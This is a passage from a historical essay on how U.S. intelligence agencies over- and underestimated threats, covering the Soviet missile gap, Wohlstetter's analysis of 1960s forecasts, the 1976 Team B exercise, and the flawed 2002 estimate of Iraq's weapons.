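Self-interest is a much more plausible explanation for how the Air Force treated new evidence. After the fruitless search of early 1960, the Army and Navy cut their figure for mid-1961 from 140 to 50, and the CIA barely changed its own. The Air Force raised its figure from 185 to 200, and its figure for mid-1963 from 640 to 700. It is very hard to see why a failed search should make anyone expect more missiles, though one could reasonably say it proves little when the searchers have seen only part of the country. The Army argued in a footnote that throwing out the negative evidence "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

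Intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command went further, maintaining in briefings with charts and photographs that the Soviets had already deployed ICBMs and were hiding them in barn silos and medieval monasteries. To anyone who believed this, every photograph showing no missiles was evidence of good camouflage, so no amount of searching could lower the estimate. Of all the claims made in these years, this one most deserves to be called threat inflation.

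### What the satellites found

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected missile sites, and Eisenhower ended the flights. Corona, a secret satellite that photographed the ground and dropped its film back to Earth, replaced them. After thirteen failures or partial successes, the fourteenth mission worked in August 1960, less than three weeks after the agencies had signed their most divided estimate. It brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined.

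One set of photographs could not settle the question. A single clear picture can reveal a missile base, but to rule out a large missile force, the agencies had to photograph nearly everywhere it could be and learn what a base looked like, both of which took about a year.

In October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that the commander of the Soviet missile forces had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to the Tyuratam test range over the following days, followed by three months without tests. They gradually worked out that a new type of ICBM had exploded at launch, killing or injuring hundreds of people. The Soviets were evidently already trying to replace the missile that the agencies expected them to deploy in large numbers. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile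 gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically non-existent, though it would not stay that way.

In June 1961 the agencies lowered their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 50 and 100 launchers. They admitted they could not tell whether they had found so little because their coverage was poor or because there was little to find. In photographs taken that month and the next, analysts identified two ICBM complexes that resembled the installations at the test range. They now knew what to look for and could rule out many suspected sites. By September, they believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs.

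The CIA told the White House that the estimate of 50 to 100 was "probably too high" before the other agencies had agreed. Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, sent the president this assessment and apologised that there had been no time to consult them. The formal correction followed on 21 September in NIE 11-8/1-61, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*), which put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Within four days the gist of it had been published by the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop, who had been one of the most vocal in warning of a gap.

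The forecast for mid-1963 was better because the agencies finally based it on things they could count. For the low figure, they assumed the Soviets had ten working launchers and would finish eight complexes of eight launchers each, which makes 74. For the high figure, they assumed 25 working launchers and twelve complexes, which makes 121. They rounded this to a range of 75 to 125, and the Soviets had 91.

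The Air Force dissented again. It now thought that the Soviets had had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 in mid-1963, though three months earlier it had forecast 550 for 1963. The photographs had evidently influenced the Air Force, but less than they influenced everyone else.

### Whether the estimates caused the scare

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who had worked on the estimates, prepared a defence of them for the director to use with the incoming Nixon administration. He acknowledged that the agencies had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects, and argued that the estimates "contributed to the 'missile gap' crisis, but they did not cause it". He attributed the crisis to the shock of Soviet successes in 1957 and to politicians' later public comparisons of predicted Soviet missiles with planned American ones. In his account, the agencies had made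 no such comparisons and had published nothing.

This account seems right about how the scare started. The Soviets launched Sputnik before NIE 11-10-57 was written, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to keep Americans frightened. In February 1959 he announced that his country had begun mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. The account explains less well why the scare lasted four years. McElroy was drawing on official figures when he spoke of a three-to-one Soviet lead. If the agencies had said in 1958 that they had no idea how many ICBMs the Soviets would build, Symington and Kennedy would have had much less support for their warnings.

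In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the writing of the estimates, called the evidence on Soviet deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer, and he felt that "we do not have the option". Military planners had to decide how many missiles to order, and if the CIA had refused to supply a number they would have used someone else's, most likely the Air Force's. That was a reasonable justification for guessing, but it was also a reason to make clear that the numbers were guesses, which the agencies did unevenly. They called the figure of 500 arbitrary in a footnote. In February 1960 they gave ranges, but even the bottom of the range for mid-1961 was 35 times the actual number.

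Most of what the CIA, the Army and the Navy wrote therefore counts as honest overestimation, although the case for it weakened with each month that nobody found a launch site. Once the agencies had good photographs, they cut their agreed figure by about three quarters in a single summer, which suggests they were not attached to the higher number.

### American missiles after the gap

The United States responded to the Soviet launches of 1957 by speeding up its own missile development. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, McElroy reported that the Pentagon had accelerated every ballistic missile programme except one. The first American ICBMs were in place in 1959. By 1961, and probably by 1959, the missile gap was in America's favour.

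The government did not respond to the discovery by cutting its forces to the Soviet level. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, wanted to match the next generation of American ICBMs to the Soviet force, but had to rely on forecasts of how large that force would become. According to Gresham, a writer on military history, the Strategic Air Command was thinking of 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Even with McNamara's restraint, the country eventually built about 1,000, while the Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963.

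The false estimates don't fully explain that. In the September 1961 estimate, the agencies warned that the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, and a government that expects its rival to catch up has some reason to keep building. Soviet leaders did decide to catch up, and the agencies, which had greatly overestimated the Soviet buildup, now underestimated it. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* describes the forecasts of the 1960s as a failure to recognise how much those leaders would sacrifice to match the American missiles.

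## Soviet missiles underestimated in the 1960s, and the Team B exercise of 1976

After overestimating Soviet missiles from 1957 to 1961, American officials underestimated them for most of the following decade. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter documented this in a 1974 study, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?". He was disputing a popular theory that officials always exaggerated the Soviet threat, built too many weapons and so drove the Soviets to build more. His numbers are the strongest historical evidence against the idea that security agencies always overestimate threats.

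### Wohlstetter's count

*Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reprints a 1976 essay in which Wohlstetter sets out his data and answers a critic. He went through the annual statements that secretaries of defense made to Congress from 1962 to 1972 and collected every long-term prediction of Soviet strategic missiles and bombers that he could check by mid-1972. He preferred these to other forecasts because they gave dates and quantities, and because the secretaries used them to justify their budgets. Most predictions gave a high and a low figure.

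In the 51 forecasts by U.S. defense secretaries, the low figure never exceeded what the Soviets actually deployed, the midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times. In February 1962, for example, the forecast for mid-1967 was 350 to 650 ICBM launchers, but the Soviets had nearly 700 by then. The secretaries also kept expecting the Soviets to retire more bombers than they did.

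The secret estimates were also too low. NIE 11-8-63, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), since published by the U.S. State Department, forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. Garthoff, a scholar who had once worked on such estimates, puts the later count at 858 in his history *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

The agencies reached the figure of 400 by assuming that the Soviets would build slowly, put more of their missiles in protected silos and spend the money they saved on the civilian economy, missile defence or space. They reached 700 by assuming more unprotected launchers, and over 200 of a new type. They did not think in either case that the Soviets were trying to match the United States in numbers.

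This was a fair reading of the evidence in October 1963. The Soviets had stopped deploying ICBMs for much of the previous summer and autumn. In spring 1963, the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963) had forecast 250 to 325 launchers by mid-1964. In October the agencies cut that forecast to between 205 and 235, which proved accurate because the Soviets had about 209, but the agencies were wrong about the six years that followed.

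The following forecasts are harder to excuse. The table gives the figures that Garthoff reports.

| Estimate | ICBM launchers expected | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

In 1964 the agencies kept the previous year's forecast range but applied it to a date one year later. Even the Air Force, which dissented, expected no more than 900 missiles. In the 1965 estimate, the agencies explicitly assumed that the Soviets wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and had no other use for strategic missiles. American officials thought a few hundred missiles aimed at cities would deter anyone, and they assumed Soviet leaders agreed.

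Wohlstetter suspected that embarrassment over the missile gap also contributed to the underestimates. In January 1964 Robert McNamara warned Congress that officials had "consistently overestimated" Soviet ICBMs, and gave three examples from 1959 to 1961. He then presented a forecast for 1967 whose midpoint proved 120 launchers too low. McNamara was resisting the armed services' requests for more weapons at the time, so a low Soviet figure was useful to him. Officials can evidently benefit from understating a threat as well as from exaggerating it.

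The Air Force forecast far more missiles than the other agencies in 1961 and 1962, but it moved towards their forecasts each year and accepted their range, with a condition, in autumn 1967. It stopped dissenting on the high side just when the evidence for a higher forecast was strongest, as the number of Soviet silos had risen by 380 in the preceding twelve months.

### How much the count proves

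Michael Nacht, a critic of Wohlstetter, accepted that the forecasts had been low but argued that they improved. Wohlstetter replied with an imaginary forecaster who predicts every year that an enemy will add 10 missiles, while the enemy adds 100. In the first year the forecaster predicts a total of 10 and the enemy has 100, so the forecast is 10 percent of the actual total. In the tenth year the forecaster can already see 900 missiles and predicts 910, but the enemy has 1,000. The forecast is now 91 percent of the actual total, even though the forecaster still underestimates each year's additions by 90 missiles.

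To avoid this, Wohlstetter excluded the silos that officials already knew were finished or under construction, and compared only predicted and actual additions. The predictions averaged about a third of what the Soviets built, and grew worse by about eight percentage points a year. This is a good answer to Nacht. It also makes the forecasts after about 1965 look less like honest mistakes, because officials could see the silos being built and kept predicting that construction would soon slow.

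Another critic, in The New York Review of Books, objected that the history of the previous twenty years showed "quite the reverse" of what Wohlstetter claimed. The declassified estimates support Wohlstetter on the number of ICBMs in the 1960s. But he began his count in 1962, just after the missile gap, the most famous overestimate of the Cold War, and he counted launchers and bombers without considering how well they worked. His 51 predictions are also far from being 51 independent pieces of evidence, because they came from one department that repeated the same wrong assumption about a Soviet build-up every year. The missile gap was also largely one error repeated over several estimates.

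The agencies often erred in both directions at once, which is a better reason to doubt a constant upward bias. From 1954 to early 1957, while they were overestimating the bombers that could reach America, they expected Soviet medium jet bombers to level off at about 700. By 1960 the Soviets had more than twice that many. In February 1960, while still forecasting far too many ICBMs, the agencies expected the Soviets to deploy 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets eventually deployed 709. Garthoff attributes these underestimates to American analysts' habit of treating Europe and Asia as peripheral, which the Soviets did not do. Another possible reason is that no American service stood to gain as much from a Soviet bomber that could reach only Germany as from one that could reach America. But neither explanation accounts for the later underestimates of ICBMs.

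### The three panels

Wohlstetter wrote in 1976 that it would be unfortunate to swing from understatement to "the opposite extreme". By then the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, was demanding a harsher assessment of Soviet forces. The fullest official account of what followed is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

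In August 1975 the board's chairman, George Anderson, a retired admiral, proposed to President Ford that outsiders produce a "competitive analysis" of the evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to first examine an estimate that was still being prepared. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again for the outside analysis in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

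The outsiders formed three panels, together called Team B, and members of the board took an active part in choosing them. Two panels studied technical questions, including the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third studied Soviet objectives. The panels had the same secret data as the agencies' analysts, wrote their drafts separately and then met the analysts in three formal sessions. The agencies made the contest more unequal than necessary by sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known, articulate opponents.

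Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives, the one people usually mean by "Team B". Its advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran of many Cold War administrations, and Paul Wolfowitz, who had written his doctorate under Wohlstetter. The panel's members wrote in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that they had been "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates suggested, and nobody commissioned a panel to make the opposite case.

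Twelve weeks later, Pipes and his colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union sought superiority in every branch of military power, believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and was committed to eventual "global Soviet hegemony". They thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. They blamed the intelligence agencies' complacency mainly on mirror-imaging. In their view, American analysts regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed that Soviet generals did too.

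Details soon leaked to the press. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper claim that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate, but the panel's view of Soviet aims spread. In 1978 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who admired the exercise, wrote that this view had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy".

### How the claims fared

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half its warheads would land. In 1974 the agencies thought this radius was about 470 metres at best for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads. After Team B challenged them, they generally assumed about 400 metres. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet archives to show that the radius was 650 to 700 metres. The agencies were therefore already overestimating Soviet accuracy when the outside critics persuaded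 them to raise their estimate further.

American analysts put the accuracy of the next set of missiles, which mattered more, at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners, who had the test results, put it at 350 to 400. Suppose that a warhead must land within 300 metres of a silo to destroy it. If half of all warheads land within 250 metres of the target, two warheads have about an 86 percent chance of destroying the silo. If half land within 400 metres, the chance is about 54 percent. An attacker who expected 86 percent might hope to disarm the United States, but at 54 percent hundreds of American missiles would survive and could be launched in return.

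In 1981 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of America's Minuteman silos by aiming two warheads at each. Podvig calculates that they barely reached that capability in 1991. Team B was only partly to blame, because the revision from 470 to 400 metres was small. The larger error came when the agencies apparently mistook modified missiles, first tested in 1977, for the more accurate generation they expected in the 1980s. Both errors were in the direction Team B had urged. They added to the fear of a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, which helped justify a new American ICBM and a new submarine missile.

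Team B expected the Soviets to continue with the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, and to hide how many parts they were making for it. Soviet records list the missile, under its Russian name Temp-2S, among the systems the Soviets never deployed.

In 1976 the Soviets had just over 20 of their new Backfire bombers, and US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether they were meant for attacking America or for targets nearer the Soviet Union. Team B thought that "perhaps 500" might leave the factory by early 1984. It argued that so many, added to the smaller Fencer bombers already facing NATO, would seem excessive for Europe and China alone. Team B was using a production forecast as evidence of Soviet intentions. Garthoff writes that the Soviets deployed the Backfire for missions around their own periphery, as the CIA had expected. Team B's argument was itself a good example of mirror-imaging, since Team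 B reasoned that the Soviets could refuel the Backfire in flight to attack America because the US Air Force planned to do the same with its shorter-range FB-111 to attack the Soviet Union.

Team B had a strong point about Soviet military spending. The agencies had long put it at 6 to 8 percent of national output, and new evidence, including testimony from someone who had seen the budget, had just forced them to double their figure for 1970. Team B concluded that the needs of the civilian economy had not limited Soviet strategic forces and were unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. That conclusion did not follow, because the agencies had found that Soviet weapons cost twice as much as they had thought, without finding twice as many weapons. A country that pays double for the same missiles carries a heavier burden and has less room to build more. By the end of the 1980s the Soviet economy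 was in open crisis.

The encyclopedia entry *Team B* quotes Garthoff's conclusion that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" proved wrong. He seems right about the criticisms concerning weapons, but too harsh on those concerning spending and the mirror-imaging of the 1960s, when analysts assumed that Soviet leaders thought like American ones.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Team B's argument about submarines has a more serious flaw than a bad forecast. American missile submarines were hard to attack because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. In 1975 the agencies judged that the Soviets had little chance of learning to find them within ten years. Team B replied, reasonably, that Americans knew too little about Soviet research to be so confident, and that the chance was not zero.

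The Soviets had been spending heavily since the mid-1960s on detecting submarines by means other than sound, such as their magnetic effects or the disturbance they leave in the water. Given this effort, Team B found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" to be "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems, though the more obvious explanation was that the research had not worked.

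The argument is persuasive because part of it is correct. Suppose an analyst starts with a 40 percent chance that the Soviets have a detection system the Americans would notice, a 20 percent chance that they have one the Americans would not notice, and a 40 percent chance that they have none. The Americans look and find nothing. This rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two in a ratio of 20 to 40, so the chance of a hidden system rises from 20 percent to 33 percent. But the chance that the Soviets have any system at all falls from 60 percent to 33 percent. Finding nothing should therefore make the analyst less worried overall, even though the only system still possible is a hidden one.

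An analyst who looks only at the first of these changes can never conclude that there is no threat, because a sighting would prove that the weapon exists and the lack of one would suggest that the enemy is hiding it. The intelligence officers who had judged that Soviet ICBMs were in medieval monasteries reasoned the same way.

Governments do hide weapons, so a photograph that shows none does not prove that none exist. Analysts can work out beforehand what even a hidden weapon would require. A working system for finding submarines, for example, would probably need sea trials, trained crews and ships that behaved differently once they had it. If analysts look for these things and do not find them, they should consider a hidden system less likely. CIA analysts did something like this in 1960, when they calculated how many construction workers a large Soviet missile force would need. The American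 government does not seem to have believed that its submarines were about to become detectable, since it went on to develop a new missile for them.

### Soviet doctrine

Team B's defenders have a stronger case on doctrine. Soviet military writers did say that a nuclear war would have a winner, and the state prepared for such a war by training civilians to evacuate cities and protecting more than 700 command posts and other facilities against nuclear attack. The agencies had tended to discount these writings as exhortation. But they had wrongly assumed in the 1960s that the Soviets would be satisfied with a modest deterrent, so they had good reason to listen to people who took Soviet doctrine seriously. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained in the Senate report that the agencies were still judging Soviet forces by American ideas of deterrence. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the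 Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing this habit, known as mirror-imaging, and argues that American analysts have not entirely given it up.

Team B inferred what Soviet leaders believed from what their doctrine said. It argued that Communist rulers could not tell their own officials one thing and mean another without throwing their administration into confusion. Interviews with former Soviet officials, summarised in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), suggest that they could do this. A 1968 defence ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. The official ideology held that the country could survive such a war, but nobody in the leadership believed it.

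Retired officers may want to appear more peaceable than they were, and Podvig accepts that their testimony needs support from documents. He finds some in the records of Soviet missile programmes. Around 1970 Soviet leaders argued so bitterly over nuclear strategy that the dispute became known as the "small civil war". They chose to put new missiles in hardened silos, so that enough would survive an American attack to retaliate, rather than keep a vulnerable force that would have been useful only in a first strike. That decision and the missiles' poor accuracy suggest that Team B understood the doctrine well but misjudged the people who were supposed to follow it.

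Preparing to win a war is also weak evidence of wanting one. In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, a defence of the exercise written ten years later, Pipes recalls an American official who said that someone in his job should be impeached for failing to plan to win a war. Pipes took this as a sign that Washington had finally given up its illusions about nuclear weapons. But if a sensible American official would plan to win simply because it was his job, a sensible Soviet official would do the same.

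### Choosing the critics

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and found that Team B had made some valid criticisms. But it concluded that the choice of members for the panel on objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for an effort to force a bleaker estimate.

Moynihan answered that the board wanted to find out why the estimates had been misleading, so it naturally chose people who disagreed with them. He wrote that in 1962 one would have chosen people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for letting dissenters make their case, as a court lets a prosecutor do. But a court doesn't treat the prosecutor's belief that the defendant is guilty as additional evidence. Anyone who knew how the board had picked the panel could have predicted its conclusion,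 so the conclusion alone gave the government no new reason to think the threat was greater. Only the panel's arguments could do that, and someone impartial had to weigh them.

Wallop objected that the committee had examined procedures without deciding who was right about the Soviet Union, which matters most. He had a point, but later evidence has not supported the side he was defending. Although the committee praised the technical panels for their constructive exchanges with the agencies, the estimate of missile accuracy ended up further from the truth. A panel assigned to argue that Soviet missiles were less accurate than the agencies believed would have had the better case.

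For the dispute over submarines, Team B itself recommended a review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality as concerns the outcome". The board should have applied that test to all three panels. Anyone appointing outsiders to review an AI security body should apply it too, because outside critics can correct an agency's bias only if they were not chosen for their conclusions.

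## The estimate of Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded the following March, mainly citing this danger. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles and no nuclear programme. The Cold War estimates had mostly been forecasts, which could turn out wrong because the Soviets changed their plans. The Iraq estimate was mainly about what the country already had, so its errors are much harder to attribute to bad luck.

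The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), often named after its chairmen, Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments. It also described in detail an order for aluminium tubes, the evidence that mattered most to the nuclear estimate.

### The aluminium tubes

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than the agencies had thought. The agencies then watched for a revival of the programme, and as late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not seem to have taken any major steps towards reviving it. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought these were most likely for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the kind of uranium needed for a bomb.

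Specialists at the Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. Iraq already made an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, and had declared it to inspectors in 1996. The new tubes had exactly the same dimensions and were made of the same alloy. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) agreed with the Energy Department, as did the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected Iraq's nuclear sites.

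The CIA argued that nobody needed such strong, precise and expensive tubes for rockets. But at least fourteen countries made rockets from the same alloy. The tubes cost up to $17.50 each, less than the $19.27 that an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department for a less precise version. Their tolerances did seem unusually tight for a rocket, but Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed even tighter ones, and Iraq would have had to rework the new tubes before using them in a centrifuge.

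Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated that a centrifuge made from the tubes would have done only a fifth to a quarter of the work of the prototype Iraq had built before the Gulf War. Iraq would therefore have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to produce one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run that many. INR thought the size of the order and Iraq's lack of effort to keep it secret suggested the tubes were for rockets.

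The CIA was confident partly because the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, thought it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were rocket casings. The centre's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. One CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused in September 2002, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

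All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this when it told senior officials about the dispute. But this was weak evidence that Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

### How the estimate recorded the dispute

The October 2002 NIE recorded the dissent. In the CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002), released from the classified text, "most agencies" saw the tubes and some other purchases as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium again. The Energy Department's disagreement about the tubes appears in a parenthesis. INR wrote separately at the end that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a revived programme.

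The "most agencies" that believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme disagreed about the evidence. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that they would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from the rest, which included a report, based on forged documents, that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. A reader who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view that the other evidence was not enough would have agreed with INR, the only agency that dissented.

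The Energy Department's position puzzled other officials at the time. One former intelligence officer told the commission that it had "made sense politically but not substantively". The department's analyst denied that there was political pressure, but conceded that the department had not wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

### What the public heard

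On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear weapons programmes. The agencies had not yet written an NIE devoted to Iraq's weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate's later inquiry. Senator Richard Durbin asked for one on 9 September, and the agencies produced it in about three weeks.

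A public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), appeared within days of the secret one. It began as a separate paper that the White House had requested in May. The public text omits the words "We judge that", which precede the secret text's statement that Iraq has continued its weapons programmes. It also omits the secret text's acknowledgement that "We lack specific information on many key aspects". It mentions that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the government's leading centrifuge experts.

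Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, acknowledged the controversy over the tubes when he addressed the UN Security Council in February 2003, though he argued for the CIA's view. Americans could therefore have learned that experts disagreed, but they had no way of telling which experts deserved more trust.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The table sets the estimate's main judgments beside the group's findings, as the WMD Commission reports them.

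| Subject | NIE, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding it and will probably have a weapon this decade | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it since 1991, and its ability to do so had decayed |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies: for centrifuges | Best explained by 81-millimetre rockets |
| Foreign uranium | Iraq is "vigorously trying" to get it | No sign of any attempt after 1991; Iraq apparently turned down one offer |
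| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tons, much of it added in the past year | Iraq destroyed its stocks after the Gulf War |
| Biological weapons | Programme active, and mostly larger than before the Gulf War | Iraq destroyed its stocks after the Gulf War |

The group did find signs that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, hoped to resume nuclear work once UN sanctions ended. It also found that shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting cruder home-made tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad, which could puzzle an honest analyst. The group attributed this to Iraqi engineers who, afraid of their superiors, had tightened the specifications to look as if they were solving the rockets' accuracy problems.

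### Assumptions built on assumptions

The first major inquiry was the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the committee found that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee also blamed "group think", a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes.

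The WMD Commission described a more specific fault, which it called "layering", in which analysts based one judgment on another and forgot how uncertain the first had been. The figure of up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, for example, came largely from gaps in Iraq's earlier accounts of its weapons and from its capacity to make more. Analysts then saw unusual movements at ammunition depots in satellite photographs, took them for deliveries of chemical weapons to the army, and concluded that Iraq had recently enlarged its stock. After the war, the agency that interprets such photographs decided that the movements were unrelated to chemical weapons.

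Confidence about one kind of weapon could also remove doubts about another. A senior analyst recalled that the chemical specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons. Then reports came in from Curveball, an Iraqi defector handled by a foreign intelligence service, who described mobile factories for biological weapons. He had made the story up, but the specialists reasoned that if Iraq was hiding such factories, it was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

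Suppose a conclusion is true only if three judgments are right, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right if the ones before it are. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, but an analyst who treats the first two as settled will report 70 percent.

Some analysts also leaned towards the worst case because they expected American troops to face whatever Iraq had. That is a sensible way to prepare soldiers, but the NIE did not disclose it, whereas a CIA paper on Iraq's possible links with al-Qaeda had described its approach as aggressive.

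### Political pressure

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment. Every analyst it questioned denied having altered a conclusion. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, notes that the Senate report contains no evidence of such influence either.

Critics were unconvinced. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift between earlier assessments and the NIE "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. After the commission reported, Carnegie (2005) pointed to a passage deep in the report about CIA analysts who had lost their positions for "causing waves" over Curveball. This is a serious charge against the CIA, but it concerns events in late 2003, after the invasion. It shows that managers punished people who wanted to admit a mistake, but not that politicians had demanded the mistake.

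The dates also count against the simplest version of the charge, because the CIA adopted its centrifuge theory in 2001, well before the public campaign for war. Subtler influence is more plausible. One senior intelligence officer described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly took war for granted, though he did not think it had dictated their conclusions. The commission itself accepted that some analysts expected dissent to be unwelcome. People who work in such an atmosphere may conform and still sincerely say that nobody pressed them, so their denials are stronger evidence against orders than against conformity.

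### Who controlled the evidence

In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) argues that the threat was exaggerated because leaders had already chosen their policy and picked the intelligence that would win support for it, not because the agencies made mistakes.

Open debate is supposed to expose bad arguments for war, because opponents can check the claims. Kaufmann argues that it failed to do so in 2002 largely because the executive controlled the secret evidence. It could publish the analyses that helped its case and hold back the rest, and the public tended to assume that a president knew more than his critics. Kaufmann also blames the way officials reframed the issue, the weakness of the press and the opposition, and the shock of the attacks of 11 September 2001. He sees all of these except the shock of the attacks as lasting features of American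 politics, so he thinks such failures could happen again.

The missile gap supports part of this, since Eisenhower kept his grounds for doubting it secret. In 2002 the doubts again stayed mostly secret, but this time the White House raised the alarm. Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, compares Iraq with early estimates of the Soviet threat and with the escalation in Vietnam. In each case an administration had to persuade Congress and the public that national security required its policy. The comparison makes Iraq look less unusual. But Cavanaugh chose cases of inflation, so they cannot show how often presidents try to inflate a threat and fail.

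Kaufmann says that the information needed to refute nearly all the claims was available outside the government as well as inside. If so, secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, which is a problem for his argument. Members of Congress could also read the classified NIE, with its dissents, before they voted to authorise force in October 2002. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects both executive power and public fear as explanations, and stresses that opponents of the war had already fallen silent by early 2002. Control of the evidence probably made the case for war harder to rebut, but many people who could have rebutted it did not try.

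### Whether the errors were reasonable

The political scientist Robert Jervis was more forgiving and thought most of the analysts' errors were reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden a large nuclear programme and obstructed inspectors. Anyone who knew that history would have thought Saddam was probably still hiding something. Better analysis should have made the agencies less certain, but probably would not have led them to the truth. The WMD Commission partly agreed, calling the analysts' starting assumption "not unreasonable".

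Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on a scholars' blog, criticises Jervis for holding the agencies responsible for the debacle. But Jervis did not think the agencies' failure had caused the war, and E-International Relations' *Why Did ‘Intelligence’ Fail Britain and America in Iraq?* quotes his view that the administration "would not be deflected by new information". According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate inquiry, conceded that Congress might not have authorised force if it had known the truth. Both men could be right if the administration had already decided on war but still needed Congress's votes.

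Jervis's defence is strongest for chemical and biological weapons, which are fairly easy to hide. It is much weaker for the nuclear programme, because enriching uranium requires large, fixed installations. Kaufmann points out that the IAEA had dismantled Iraq's old installations in the 1990s and came to consider the chance of hidden duplicates "remote".

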